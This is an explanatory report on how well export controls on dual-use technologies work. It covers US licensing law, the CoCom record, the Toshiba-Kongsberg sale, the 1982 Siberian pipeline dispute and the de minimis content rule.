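# How well export controls on dual-use technologies work when firms are multinational and research is done abroad

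## What is an export control, and how can one tell whether it worked?

An export control is a rule that requires firms and people to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or knowledge abroad. Most Western states apply such rules to weapons, and many also apply them to dual-use technology, meaning goods, software or know-how with both civilian and military uses, such as machine tools, lasers, encryption software and computer chips.

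Dual-use controls are harder to run than arms controls. Missiles have few buyers, nearly all of them governments, while a fast computer chip has thousands of legitimate buyers. The firm that designs the chip may have it made in a second country, run a laboratory in a third and hire engineers from thirty more. A government can control what leaves its own ports, but by then the technology may already be on sale, or under development, in another country.

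Export controls date back at least to the eighteenth century, when Britain banned the export of textile machinery and several prominent Americans, encouraged by Alexander Hamilton, set out to evade the ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021). Before 1940, the United States had no legal means of controlling peacetime exports to potential enemies. *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls*, a National Academies study from the 1980s, recounts that American firms could sell almost anything to Germany, Italy or Japan until the fighting began. Congress gave the President power to control exports in 1940 and kept that power in force after the war through the Export Control Act of 1949. Members of Congress still remembered the goods sold to Japan and "subsequently used against our own people". The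 present statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, has no expiry date.

### The legal vocabulary

American law divides export controls between two sets of regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern dual-use items. The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which govern items that the government classes as munitions. BIS's *Part 730*, the opening chapter of the EAR, explains that the EAR also cover purely civilian goods and some military items too minor for ITAR.

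BIS works from a control list, which names items and the technical thresholds at which control begins. The University of South Alabama's *Examples of dual-use items*, written for the university's researchers, sets out the list's ten categories, which include nuclear items, electronics, computers, and propulsion systems and spacecraft. Entries can be very exact. In the 1980s, the National Academies found one for pulse modulators with a peak power above 20 megawatts. It also found entries that were deliberately broad, such as "other electronic and precision instruments", to cover products nobody had yet thought to list.

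An export licence is the government's permission to send a controlled item abroad or disclose it to a foreigner. The exporter looks up the item on the control list and the destination on a country chart, which together usually determine whether a licence is necessary. Sometimes the buyer or the intended use determines this instead, so an unlisted product can need a licence if it is going to a weapons programme. Under *Part 736* of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a person may export without a licence unless the regulations state otherwise. Only a small share of exports need a licence application, but BIS handled about 30,500 applications in 2025, taking 62 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review any application, and disagreements among them can go as high as the President.

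ITAR is stricter. In the system that the National Academies described, the State Department had to approve every transaction and approved none for actual or potential adversaries. A foreign owner needed the department's written consent to resell an item, even to someone in the same country. ITAR also covers services, such as training foreigners to design or repair a weapon. The Congressional Research Service (2026) distinguishes licences, which exporters use mainly for defence articles, from agreements, which they use for services and broader transfers of technical data.

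Which list a product is on matters a great deal to the firm selling it. The Obama administration moved less sensitive parts from the munitions list to the Commerce list, and between 2010 and 2018 the State Department's yearly caseload fell by 56.2 per cent while the caseload of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security rose by 54.6 per cent. The Congressional Research Service calculated that the combined total fell from 104,133 to 71,294, because many of the parts no longer needed an individual licence for export to low-risk countries.

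Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, an item of US origin remains subject to the EAR wherever it is in the world, even after its first sale. If a German company resells an American instrument to a buyer in India, that transfer from one foreign country to another is a re-export and may need a US licence. Some goods made abroad are also subject to the EAR because they contain more than a set share of controlled American parts (the de minimis rule) or because their makers used certain American technology (the foreign direct product rule).

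An export can also take place without anything leaving the country. When someone in the United States discloses controlled technology or source code to a foreign national, the law treats the disclosure as an export to that person's country, called a deemed export. The disclosure can be a conversation or a look at equipment that reveals how it works. The EAR determine a person's country by their most recent citizenship or permanent residency, whereas ITAR count every country where the person has ever held either, according to JD Supra's *Hot Topics in International Trade*, a lawyers' briefing. A former Iranian citizen who is now a Canadian citizen is therefore Canadian under the EAR, and both Iranian and Canadian under ITAR. The EAR do not cover published information, the results of fundamental research or ordinary university teaching, which may partly explain why there are few deemed-export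 cases. BIS reviewed 1,320 deemed-export applications in 2019, about 4 per cent of its total, and 44.2 per cent of them concerned Chinese nationals.

Governments have also tried to act together. From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies coordinated their controls against the Soviet bloc through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. Bown (2020), in *Export Controls*, describes it as an informal body with no treaty, established in secret. Its members kept common lists of munitions, atomic-energy items and dual-use goods, and each could veto what went on them. CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, dates from 1996 and has 42 members, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group. Members agree on lists, but under the Arrangement's *Initial Elements* (1996) each decides alone whether to license a sale,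 and one member's refusal does not oblige the others to refuse.

### What governments want from a control

The 1949 Act gave three reasons for controlling exports: to prevent shortages at home, to further foreign policy and to protect national security. The first soon became less important. The other two cover several quite different purposes, and a control can serve one of these purposes well while failing at another.

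A government may want to deny the target an item altogether, or only to delay its getting it. Denial was CoCom's founding idea, and Wallerstein and Snyder, in *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy*, use the term of the time, "technology denial". By the early 1950s, however, the NATO countries had given up on matching the Soviet bloc's troop numbers and were relying on better weapons instead. Delay is enough for that strategy, provided that the West has the next generation of technology ready by the time the adversary gets the current one. Wallerstein and Snyder stress that the lead therefore depends on new inventions at home as much as on secrecy.

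Licensing also lets a government watch an industry. The Senate report on the 1949 Act counted "close scrutiny" of industrial shipments as a benefit of licensing. An office that approves almost every application can still be useful, because it learns who is buying what and can refuse the occasional order that looks wrong.

Governments also use export controls for bargaining. President Nixon resisted a general loosening of the controls because he preferred to relax them piecemeal in return for better Soviet behaviour. In 2018 the Commerce Department cut off the Chinese telecommunications firm ZTE from American parts for breaking a settlement over its sales to Iran and North Korea. President Trump overruled the department in the middle of trade talks with China. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the measures that the United States and China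 took against each other in 2025 as "bargaining chips" that had no place in export control. That June, China agreed to license rare-earth exports, and the United States agreed to lift its new controls and allow licensed sales of the H20, an AI chip made by the American firm Nvidia, but by late September the United States had issued another new rule.

A government that lifts an export control in exchange for a concession has succeeded if it wanted a bargain, but has abandoned its policy if it wanted to deny access to the technology. Officials who promised denial can still claim success when the item gets through by saying the control delayed it, or, if the delay was short, that it gave them leverage. A fair test therefore has to use the aim they stated at the start.

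### Three yardsticks, and what would have happened anyway

By the demanding standard that the economist Thomas Schelling set in 1958, export controls should reduce another country's military strength by enough to justify the harm to the country that imposes them, including any loss of its own military strength. Darrow Godeski Merton adopts this standard in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* (2025) and finds that hardly anyone has applied it rigorously. Applying it means measuring the target's access to the item, the capability the target reaches, and the harm to the controlling country.

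A country can gain access to a technology without gaining much capability from it. In the 1970s Xerox sold the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers. A 1975 survey cited by Merton found many of them idle years later, while 85 per cent of Soviet design offices still copied drawings by hand with tracing paper. The Cold War record as a whole is somewhat similar. Lind and Mastanduno, in *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), conclude that CoCom did not keep key technologies from the Soviet Union. Yet the CIA estimated in 1986 that the Soviet semiconductor industry was eight to nine years behind the American one.

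The CIA judged that export controls were only "possibly" a factor in that lag of eight or nine years and put more of the blame on Soviet production and management. To know what the controls contributed, one would have to know how far behind Soviet chipmakers would have been with free access to Western equipment. Nobody can observe this counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the control. Merton thinks the best indirect evidence is how hard Moscow lobbied against the controls. The lobbying is decent evidence that Soviet officials felt the effects of the controls, but it doesn't show how many years they added to the lag.

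Judging a control by its effect on access also requires a counterfactual, because a target that never planned to buy an item loses nothing when it cannot. The same is true of cost. After Congress tightened the rules on satellite exports in a 1999 defence act, European makers gained, and Merton reports that the American share of the world market for commercial satellites fell from 73 per cent in 1995 to 25 per cent in 2005. However, the comparison starts four years before the act, and European firms might have taken some of those customers under any rules. The controls probably account for part of the fall, but two market shares ten years apart are not enough to determine how much.

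Official reporting mostly avoids this problem. The 2018 Act requires the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to tell Congress each year what effect the controls have had. In its report for fiscal year 2025, BIS wrote that they had "a positive impact" on both national security and American scientific leadership. The figures in the report measure activity, such as 1,840 checks on buyers in 73 countries and about $324 million in penalties during 2025, up from about $16 million in 2024. The rise in penalties could reflect better policing or more smuggling, and the report contains no estimate of what the targets would have bought without the controls.

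### Turning a shortage into a delay

Delay is the easiest of these effects to put into numbers. Suppose that, with no control, a country would hold 100 units of some machine this year, 90 from foreign suppliers and 10 from its own factories. A control stops all lawful sales. Smugglers bring in 20 units, and the country's own factories, which now have a stronger incentive to produce, make 30, so the country holds 50 units instead of 100.

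The control has halved the country's holdings, to 50. Measuring only lawful exports, which fell from 90 to zero, would wrongly suggest complete denial. If the holdings would otherwise have doubled every year, the country would have reached 50 one year earlier, so the control has set it back by one year.

The general rule follows from the same reasoning. The delay is the distance one has to go back along the path without the control to find the stock that the target actually has. Each halving takes one doubling time, so:

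delay = doubling time × log2(counterfactual stock ÷ actual stock)

Here log2 is the number of doublings needed to get from the smaller stock to the larger. The table shows the delay for several shortage sizes and growth rates.

| Units held, against 100 without the control | Stock doubles every 6 months | Stock doubles every year | Stock doubles every 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 2.5 months | 5 months | 2.1 years |
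| 50 | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
| 25 | 1 year | 2 years | 10 years |
| 10 | 20 months | 3.3 years | 16.6 years |

The faster an industry grows, the shorter the delay a given shortage causes. Even a control that keeps nine in ten machines from the target delays it by only 20 months if stocks double every six months. (The target still has only a tenth of the machines it would have had, and if a war came during those months, that ratio would matter more than the length of the delay.) The estimated delay also depends on the counterfactual. In the one-year case, it shrinks to eight months if the country would have held only 80 units without the control, and grows to 19 months if it would have held 150. The country has the same 50 machines in each case, so two analysts can agree on everything they can count and still disagree about the delay by a factor of two.

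Substitution is another weakness of the formula. The target may do the work with something the control does not cover, such as a larger number of older machines or time on machines in a third country. If these replace 25 units, the effective stock is 75 and the delay falls from a year to five months.

Users may also get more out of the machines they have, but only improvements caused by the shortage should count against the control. Suppose engineers who are short of machines learn to get 40 per cent more work from each. Their 50 units now do the work of 70, and the delay falls to about six months. But if they would have found the same improvement with 100 machines, the counterfactual rises by 40 per cent as well, the ratio is still two to one, and the delay is still a year.

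The formula's most serious weakness is that it describes a single moment, while a control can change the rate of growth. Suppose the target starts with its 50 units and the control slows its doubling time from one year to two. Two years later it has 100 units instead of 400, so the delay has grown from one year to two. Suppose instead that the target's government spends heavily on home production and the stock doubles every eight months. Two years later the target has 400 units, as it would have had without the control, and the delay is gone. Bown raised the possibility that the American measures against ZTE and the Chinese firm Huawei pushed Beijing towards a more aggressive industrial policy. A study made in the first year of a control cannot show whether the delay will grow or shrink.

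Measuring a control by the quantity it keeps out also works better for machines than for knowledge, because halving a country's machines roughly halves the work it can do, whereas a country that has one copy of a program can make as many more as it likes.

### When someone else sells the same thing

The outcome of the invented case changes if a factory in a third country makes an equally good machine and will sell it to anyone. The target buys its 90 units there and holds 100, as it would have without the control. The control causes no delay, and the controlling country's firms lose all their sales to the target. Foreign availability is the existence of a comparable product from suppliers outside the control, and it does more than any other single fact to determine whether a control can work.

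Congress first told the government to take foreign availability into account in 1969. The current American test, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, requires that the foreign item be "comparable in quality", that the target actually be able to get it, and that the supply be large enough to make the control ineffective. Quantity matters because a small foreign supplier weakens a control without making it ineffective. If the third-country factory could spare only 30 machines, on top of the 50 that the target already had, the delay would be about four months.

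People disagree about how to treat differences in quality. According to one account in the record of a 1969 congressional hearing, officials might refuse a licence for a product that had foreign rivals on the ground that the American version was significantly better. Company representatives replied that this difference in quality won them the orders, and that if they had to wait until foreign makers caught up, they would lose the market for good. Both points can be true, because an edge in quality makes a control worth having for a while, but customers who are refused the American product give a foreign competitor the money to match it.

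The 2018 Act states that controls are generally less effective when one country applies them alone to widely available items. It also directs the Secretary of State to propose new controls on emerging technologies to the international regimes. If a regime has not adopted a control after three years, officials may decide whether the United States should keep it alone.

A multinational firm can itself become the foreign supplier by making or selling the item through a unit in a country with looser rules. A company or university can also do the research abroad from the start, so there is never an export to license. People who understand the technology can move and take their knowledge with them. Bown warned that if the United States defined its controls too broadly, companies might shift research, development and production elsewhere. The controls would then have created the foreign availability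 that defeats them.

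## What did the Cold War controls achieve, and where did they fail?

The longest test of export controls was CoCom's 45-year effort to keep weapons and dual-use technology from the Soviet bloc. Conditions favoured the controllers because CoCom's members made most of the world's advanced technology and did little business with the bloc. Soviet buyers and spies still obtained much of what was on CoCom's lists, and there is no agreement about how far the controls held the Soviet military back.

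### How CoCom worked

CoCom met in Paris. By the mid-1980s its members were Japan and every NATO country except Iceland. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) puts its permanent staff at about a dozen and its budget at roughly $500,000 a year. Members did not publish the lists of controlled items, so outsiders had to infer them from each country's regulations. The secrecy kept useful information from Moscow and shielded governments from opponents at home.

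According to the National Academies in 1987, an item could go on the dual-use list if its main use was in making arms, if it contained unique know-how that would directly help an arms maker, or if it would fill a gap in Soviet military production that the bloc was unlikely to close by itself within a reasonable time. Controls were stricter for more advanced items. For the most advanced, a government needed the consent of every other member before it could license a sale to the bloc. For some less advanced items it only had to give 30 days' notice, and for the simplest it could decide alone and report the figures afterwards.

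Governments could also ask for exceptions. During the détente of the 1970s they asked for thousands a year, and the United States was prominent among the governments asking. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, members agreed to stop requesting exceptions for the Soviet Union, but they could still request them for Eastern Europe.

Each country's own customs service and police enforced the controls, and CoCom had no penalty for members that ignored the rules. Effort varied widely between countries. In the late 1980s the American export licensing office had 488 officials, while Norway had six people overseeing its whole system. Wrubel describes a 1976 case in which an American firm, Cyril Bath, wanted to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government refused, then changed its mind because France was already selling similar presses. CoCom rejected the request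 because France, which had made its sales without asking CoCom, had never admitted to them. Cyril Bath lost the order, although the Soviet Union still got its presses.

In CoCom's early years, the United States could pressure its allies because Western Europe was still rebuilding with American money. Under the Battle Act of 1951, it threatened to cut off aid to any country that would not cooperate. This threat was less effective once the Europeans and Japanese had recovered and were selling advanced products of their own.

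The controls were helped throughout by how little the two blocs traded with each other. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, the Warsaw Pact accounted for at most 10 per cent of the CoCom countries' total trade. Stalin had kept the Soviet Union and its satellites out of the Marshall Plan, the American programme for rebuilding Europe, and Marks, in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*, argues that this self-imposed isolation was itself a kind of export control. Officials in Tokyo or Oslo had relatively few shipments to the bloc to check. Western companies had hardly any factories or laboratories there, so technology could not reach it through a multinational's ordinary internal business. Governments also had less to lose by refusing a sale. Some European firms did depend on Soviet orders, however, and in 1982 a dispute over a Siberian gas pipeline badly damaged relations between Washington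 and its allies.

### The Bucy report: control know-how, not products

By the mid-1970s some people in the Pentagon thought the controls were protecting the wrong things. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon on technical matters, set up a task force under J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments. The board published the task force's findings as *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), which soon became known as the "Bucy report".

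The task force had four groups, covering airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors. Each concluded that design and manufacturing know-how contributed far more to a country's military strength than finished products. An engineer who takes a foreign product apart can see what is in it but seldom learns how to make it, and much of the know-how behind the product is out of date by the time it goes on sale. A country that has learned to design and manufacture the product can improve it, and nobody can take that knowledge back.

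The groups ranked 17 ways of transferring technology. They put turnkey factories, which a foreign firm builds, equips and hands over ready to run, at the top. Licences with extensive teaching, joint ventures, technical exchanges with continuing contact and training in advanced fields also ranked high. Trade exhibits, sales literature and plain product sales ranked lowest. The task force attributed the difference to how active the supplier was. In the most effective arrangements, the recipient asks for information, tries it out and returns with more questions, often for several years.

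The task force called this ranking "obviously arbitrary". It rests on the judgement of people who mostly worked in the industries concerned, and their firms stood to gain from freer product sales. Still, groups from four very different industries came up with almost the same order, which is some evidence for the ranking.

Bucy's task force wanted to shorten the CoCom list drastically and approve most product sales quickly. This would give officials time for the dangerous cases, such as transfers of know-how and sales of "keystone" equipment, the one machine that a production line needs before it can make a military product. The task force also had little faith in end-use statements, in which a buyer promises to use an item only for civilian purposes. The seller had to report any violation by its own customer, and it had strong reasons not to. A promise also could not stop trained programmers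 from taking their skills to a weapons project.

This thinking shifted attention from shipments to firms and people. The task force named three channels that officials could barely see: Americans working as consultants in Communist countries, citizens of those countries training at American institutes and laboratories, and Americans running foreign companies that passed on embargoed technology. It also found that in most of the industries it studied, some companies would sell know-how their competitors regarded as secret for cash or exclusive access to a state-controlled market.

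Congress endorsed the report in the Export Administration Act of 1979, and the Pentagon compiled an 800-page list of militarily critical technologies. The government was much keener on the task force's proposed new controls than on its proposed cuts. Lind and Mastanduno argue that the emphasis on know-how made the controls broader, because civilian and military products rely on the same know-how. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States pressed its allies to tighten restrictions even on personal computers with common commercial uses.

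CoCom was also badly equipped to control know-how. In some member countries the law covered goods but not technical data, and in others it covered technical data only in tangible form, such as blueprints. American law went much further. Under the rules the National Academies described in 1987, Americans were exporting technical data if they worked abroad using technical experience they had gained at home. The same concerns led to controls on university research. In 1985 Congress authorised a licence that would let a multinational move technical data freely among its approved units if it policed itself and accepted government audits, but the licence was still not in use two years later.

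### Toshiba, Kongsberg and the Soviet submarines

The best-known breach of CoCom's rules began in 1980, when a Soviet trade organisation, Tekmashimport, was looking for machines to make quieter submarine propellers. Wrubel traces the search to John Walker, an American navy man who spied for the KGB. The Soviet navy had learned from his spy ring that the Americans were tracking its submarines by their propeller noise. A milling machine that moves along many axes at once can cut the curved surface of a large propeller more smoothly, which makes the propeller quieter.

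Tekmashimport approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with an office in Moscow, which then approached Toshiba Machine, a company 50.8 per cent owned by Toshiba Corporation. In 1981 Toshiba Machine agreed to supply four nine-axis milling machines. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) gives the price as $17.4 million and describes each machine as two storeys high and weighing more than 220 tonnes. C. Itoh, one of Japan's largest trading houses, brokered the export. A trading arm of Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the software for designing propellers and the computers that guided the machines.

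CoCom's rules prohibited selling the bloc machine tools with three or more independent axes, so the companies lied to get their permits. Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry that it was exporting a two-axis model for an electric power utility in Leningrad. Nobody at the ministry questioned the application, although the model did not appear in Toshiba's sales brochures. A Japanese newspaper later reported that a ministry memo had described ways around the rules. Kongsberg told the Norwegian authorities that its equipment was for less sophisticated machines.

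The machines went to a shipyard in Leningrad, which had two installed by December 1983. Engineers from Japan and Norway made six trips to set them up, Soviet engineers went to Japan four times to check them, and the contracts included five years of service. The deal combined keystone equipment with software and continuing contact, much as Bucy's task force had feared. In 1983 Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union four more propeller machines, with five axes each, for $10.7 million and passed them off as drilling machines.

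Western intelligence agencies apparently noticed nothing until 1985. In the Japanese account, the head of Wako Koeki's Moscow office demanded money to keep quiet and wrote to CoCom when the money didn't come. Pentagon officials said they had worked it out from a series of clues. The public found out from a Detroit newspaper in April 1987.

American politicians and officials made very large claims about the damage. Senator Jesse Helms told the Senate that NATO specialists could hear Soviet submarines from 200 miles away before the sale, but from only 10 miles away after it. One Pentagon official estimated that the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development and that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion to make up for it. King's College London found estimates of the damage ranging from $1 billion to $100 billion, which is too wide a range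 to be much help in judging the true cost.

The larger claims are doubtful for several reasons. The Soviet Union was also improving its submarines on its own. By June 1987 American officials had changed their minds and believed that the five-axis machines had made the submarine propellers and that the nine-axis ones were for aircraft carriers. If so, the more famous sale, of the nine-axis machines, had little to do with submarines. The five-axis machines were not all running until late 1984, which left little time to refit a fleet before the scandal broke. Similar machines were also available elsewhere. According to Lind and Mastanduno, Toshiba had turned down earlier Soviet requests and reconsidered only after learning that French firms were selling comparable equipment. The Toshiba machines probably did help Soviet shipyards, but none of these estimates separates their effect from that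 of the French machines or of Soviet design work.

Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, at an estimated cost of more than $100 million, over three times the value of the two sales. It also barred C. Itoh from selling machine tools to those countries for three months and reprimanded Wako Koeki. Police arrested two Toshiba Machine employees, and top executives of both Toshiba Machine and its parent resigned. Norway shut down the Kongsberg trading company and charged its manager with giving false information. Japan also raised the maximum prison sentence for such offences from three years to five, and promised to increase the number of inspectors from 34 to 80.

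The machines contained no American technology, so American export law did not cover the sale. Congress could still punish the companies by restricting their access to the American market, and the Senate backed a ban of two to five years on imports from the parent companies and all their subsidiaries. Large American firms lobbied against this because their own products depended on Toshiba. Apple, for instance, had no other supplier for one of its printers. The law passed in 1988 was milder. Marks reports that it banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg for three years, but barred Toshiba Corporation only from US government business for the same period.

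The affair also stopped an attempt to loosen the controls. Two months before it became public, the National Academies had published a study that included a consultant's estimate that controls had cost the American economy $9.3 billion in 1985. The study encouraged reformers, but the Toshiba revelations then stalled them (Multinational Monitor, 1987). Wallerstein and Snyder write that the scandal ended any serious thought of liberalising the controls under President Reagan.

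### How far behind was the Soviet Union?

Much of what Western governments knew about Soviet acquisitions came from a Soviet double agent, code-named Farewell, who gave French intelligence Moscow's shopping list for Western technology from 1979 to 1981, including the roubles set aside for each item. The CIA drew on this material for public reports in 1982 and 1985. According to Lind and Mastanduno, the 1982 report found that weak enforcement of CoCom's rules had helped the Soviet Union catch up faster than expected in putting integrated circuits to military use. The CIA's deputy director, John McMahon, said that year that about 75 per cent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands had come through Soviet intelligence services, which targeted American companies at home and their subsidiaries abroad. Wallerstein and Snyder, in their history for the National Academies'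 1991 study, call the evidence of leakage "quite compelling", particularly for dual-use items under CoCom control.

CoCom therefore did not stop the Soviet Union from getting the technology on its lists. It is harder to say whether it caused a useful delay, because official estimates of the Western lead disagree. The Pentagon figures below come from *Hard Then, Harder Now*, and the National Academies' figure from the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*.

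| Who made the estimate | Field | Western or American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, for the mid-1970s | Microelectronics | 10–12 years |
| Maurice Mountain of the Pentagon, 1978 | Electronics | 2–5 years |
| Pentagon, for the mid-1980s | Microelectronics | 4–6 years |
| National Academies, 1987 | Technology in general | 5–10 years |

The two estimates for the 1970s differ by a factor of at least two, although they describe nearly the same industry. The analysts may have been comparing different stages of development, since a chip can work in a laboratory years before a factory mass-produces it or an army puts it in a missile. Some also had a stake in the answer. Mountain ran the Pentagon's export control effort and had served on Bucy's task force, and a shrinking lead was a good argument for the tighter controls the Pentagon wanted in the 1980s.

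The Pentagon also tried to put a dollar value on the controls. According to the Los Angeles Times, it estimated that free access to the controlled technology would be worth $500 million to $1 billion a year to the Soviet armed forces, and that the United States would then have to spend an extra $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion on defence to keep up. Both ends of the range imply that each dollar the Soviet Union saved would cost the United States $14.60, so the estimated benefit of the controls depends largely on that multiplier. If the extra defence spending is a yearly figure, the benefit is about as large as the $9.3 billion cost that the National Academies' consultant had estimated, and a moderately different multiplier would be enough to make the controls appear worth far more or far less than they cost.

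### CoCom or the Soviet economy?

Marks believes that export controls were critical to the West's victory in the Cold War, and perhaps the key factor alongside NATO. He cites as evidence the state of Russia after 1989, which looked to visitors like the America of the early 1950s. But CoCom did not stop Soviet factories from making good shoes or refrigerators, so the controls cannot explain all of that backwardness. Marks also says that the Soviet bloc chose its own isolation, which would have held back its economy even without controls.

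Lind and Mastanduno blame the Soviet economy for most of the lag. Soviet managers had to meet production quotas, and adopting new technology put those quotas at risk. When engineers copied a Western production line, Western firms had moved on by the time the copy was ready. Philip Hanson, who studied Soviet imports of Western technology, gives an example from the chemical industry, which stayed dependent on foreign help even though British suppliers sold it equipment and explained how to use it. At one plant, the managers made the suppliers rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify both hands and three turns counterclockwise. An industry that learned so little from so much foreign help cannot have been held back mainly by export controls. Bucy's task force had assumed instead that the Soviet Union had the engineers and suppliers to make good use of whatever it was taught.

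A defender of CoCom can reply that the controls were partly why Soviet engineers had trouble absorbing technology, since a stolen machine comes without spare parts, training or a supplier to call when it breaks down. The chemical industry may also be a poor guide to weapons, because the Soviet military had first claim on money, equipment and scientists. The Heritage Foundation's *A Need for Tighter Controls on High Tech Exports* claims that the Soviet military could turn a new technology into a working weapons system in half the time the United States needed. That figure comes from an advocate of stricter controls, but Lind and Mastanduno also accept that the Soviet military was reasonably good at innovation. Hanson himself concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities.

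The Pentagon's estimates for microelectronics give some support to both sides. If Soviet acquisitions cut the American lead from 10–12 years to 4–6 in a decade, Western technology was useful to the Soviet military, and keeping it out would have preserved some of the lead. But the lead shrank while CoCom was in force. CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its members agreed on a narrow list, and less well over the next two decades, as exceptions multiplied and Soviet intelligence got better at evading the controls. On this evidence, the controls probably caused part of the Soviet lag in military electronics, but nobody has shown how many years of it.

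The lead also depended on Western progress. The 1987 National Academies panel thought that this progress required a full exchange of technical information among scientists and engineers in the allied countries. Controls that interfered with that exchange could shorten the lead they were supposed to protect.

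## How far does one state's law reach into a multinational firm?

American export law did not cover Toshiba's milling machines, but many other European and Japanese products contained American technology or came from factories that American companies owned. A state can claim authority over a sale between two foreign countries if the item came from its territory, the maker used its technology, the seller is one of its nationals, or its nationals own the selling company. In 1982 the United States used all four grounds to order European firms not to supply a Soviet gas pipeline, but it withdrew the order within five months.

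### The Siberian pipeline dispute

European firms had contracts to supply compressors and turbines for a pipeline that would bring Siberian gas to Western Europe. On 30 December 1981, after martial law began in Poland, President Reagan banned American companies from selling the Soviet Union equipment and technical data for refining or transmitting oil and gas. The ban kept General Electric from exporting patented rotors for the European compressors, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). But some European firms already had General Electric rotors, and others could get them from factories that made them under licence.

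Officials in Washington disagreed about whether to close this gap. The CIA's *Clarification of the Scope of the December 30 1981 Sanctions* (1982) records that the State Department opposed extending the ban to foreign subsidiaries and licensees, "at least at this time", because it was still asking the allies to adopt similar measures. Reagan extended the ban anyway in June 1982, after what one official, in an oral history for the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training, later called "a huge and bloody internal administration debate".

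According to the European Community (1982), the new order barred anyone in a third country from re-exporting American oil and gas machinery to the Soviet Union without American permission. Anyone under American jurisdiction needed permission even to export goods that were not American. This included American citizens anywhere in the world and any foreign company that Americans owned or controlled. The order also covered foreign products that came directly from American technical data, if the maker had promised to follow American export rules or was paying royalties to someone under American jurisdiction. If the maker was paying royalties, the order applied no matter when the data had left the United States, so it reached designs that European firms had licensed years before.

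The Community called the order unlawful. It accepted that a state may regulate people and goods on its own territory, and its own nationals abroad. But it argued that an American shareholder did not make a French company American, and that goods and technology had no nationality. It also pointed out that American law discouraged American companies from joining other countries' boycotts.

European governments then ordered their companies to disobey. On 2 August Lord Cockfield, the British trade secretary, told the House of Lords that he had forbidden four companies to comply, including John Brown Engineering, which built turbines on Clydeside. Hansard (1982), the record of Parliament, shows that France had already given its firms similar orders. One speaker said about 3,000 British jobs were at stake, and several complained that the United States was still selling grain to the Soviet Union.

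The best-known case was Dresser France. Its head office and factory were in France, but Dresser Industries of Dallas owned nearly all of it through a company in Liechtenstein. It had agreed to supply 21 compressors, using technology its parent had licensed to it in 1976. Shipping them would break American law, but refusing would expose its employees to civil and criminal penalties in France. On 26 August it shipped three. According to Appleton's *Dresser Industries* (1984), the Commerce Department asked for an order against the company two hours after the ship sailed and got it the same day. The order cut Dresser France off from all American goods and technical data, though 12 days later the department limited the order to the oil and gas business. The department issued similar orders against French, Italian, Scottish and West German firms.

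Dresser argued that the French government had left it no choice. The American government replied that Dresser had encouraged the French order, and that an executive in the parent group could have told the French company to obey American law but chose not to. If so, the French order protected a company that already wanted to make the sale.

No American court decided whether the United States had authority over Dresser France. Appleton lists four tests of a company's nationality: where it is incorporated, where it has its main office, who owns and controls it, and where it does most of its business. Only ownership pointed to the United States, and the government relied on that. This was awkward because the Supreme Court had just held that a Japanese-owned company was American, and had to obey American employment law, because it was incorporated in New York. A Dutch court did rule on American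 authority over a foreign subsidiary. Sensor, a Dutch subsidiary of an American firm, had agreed to sell a French company 2,400 strings of geophones, instruments that detect vibrations in the ground, for delivery to the Soviet Union (Quimbee's *Compagnie Europeenne des Petroles S.A. v. Sensor Nederland B.V*). The court held that the United States could justify regulating such a subsidiary as self-protection only if its national security or creditworthiness was at stake.

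Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November 1982. In a radio address published by the Reagan Library (1982), he said the allies had agreed to sign no new contracts for Soviet gas while they studied other sources, and to strengthen their controls on strategic goods. France dissociated itself from the agreement, according to the New Zealand newspaper The Press in *France remains apart from gasline accord* (1982).

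The order did little to delay the pipeline. Appleton reports that experts expected a delay of months rather than years. Soviet factories made compressors of 10 to 16 megawatts, and engineers could use several of these together in place of the 25-megawatt Western ones. Caterpillar, an American company, lost a $90 million order for pipe-laying machines to Komatsu of Japan. If the embargo had worked, American industry would have lost $300 million to $800 million in exports, and foreign subsidiaries and licensees would have lost up to $1.6 billion. The order may have achieved more as a bargaining tool, but the allies' concessions were partly promises of study and monitoring, and the allies might have made some concessions without the order.

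The United States kept its claims over re-exports. Britain and the United States agreed in November 1984 to consult each other about them, and Britain raised about 20 cases with Washington in the three years to March 1986, according to Hansard (1986).

### How much American content makes a product American?

American dual-use rules now depend more on the item than on who owns the seller. A French subsidiary of an American company can generally sell a wholly French product without an American licence. If the product contains American parts, the de minimis rule determines whether it needs one.

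Suppose a German company sells a machine for $1 million, and $200,000 of that is the value of American parts that would themselves need a licence for the country where the machine is going. The controlled American content is:

$200,000 ÷ $1,000,000 = 20 per cent

For most countries, including China, the threshold is 25 per cent. The machine is below it, so its American parts do not trigger a licence requirement. For Iran, Cuba and North Korea the threshold is 10 per cent, so the same machine comes under American law. To get down to 10 per cent, the company would have to replace $100,000 worth of American parts with parts from elsewhere.

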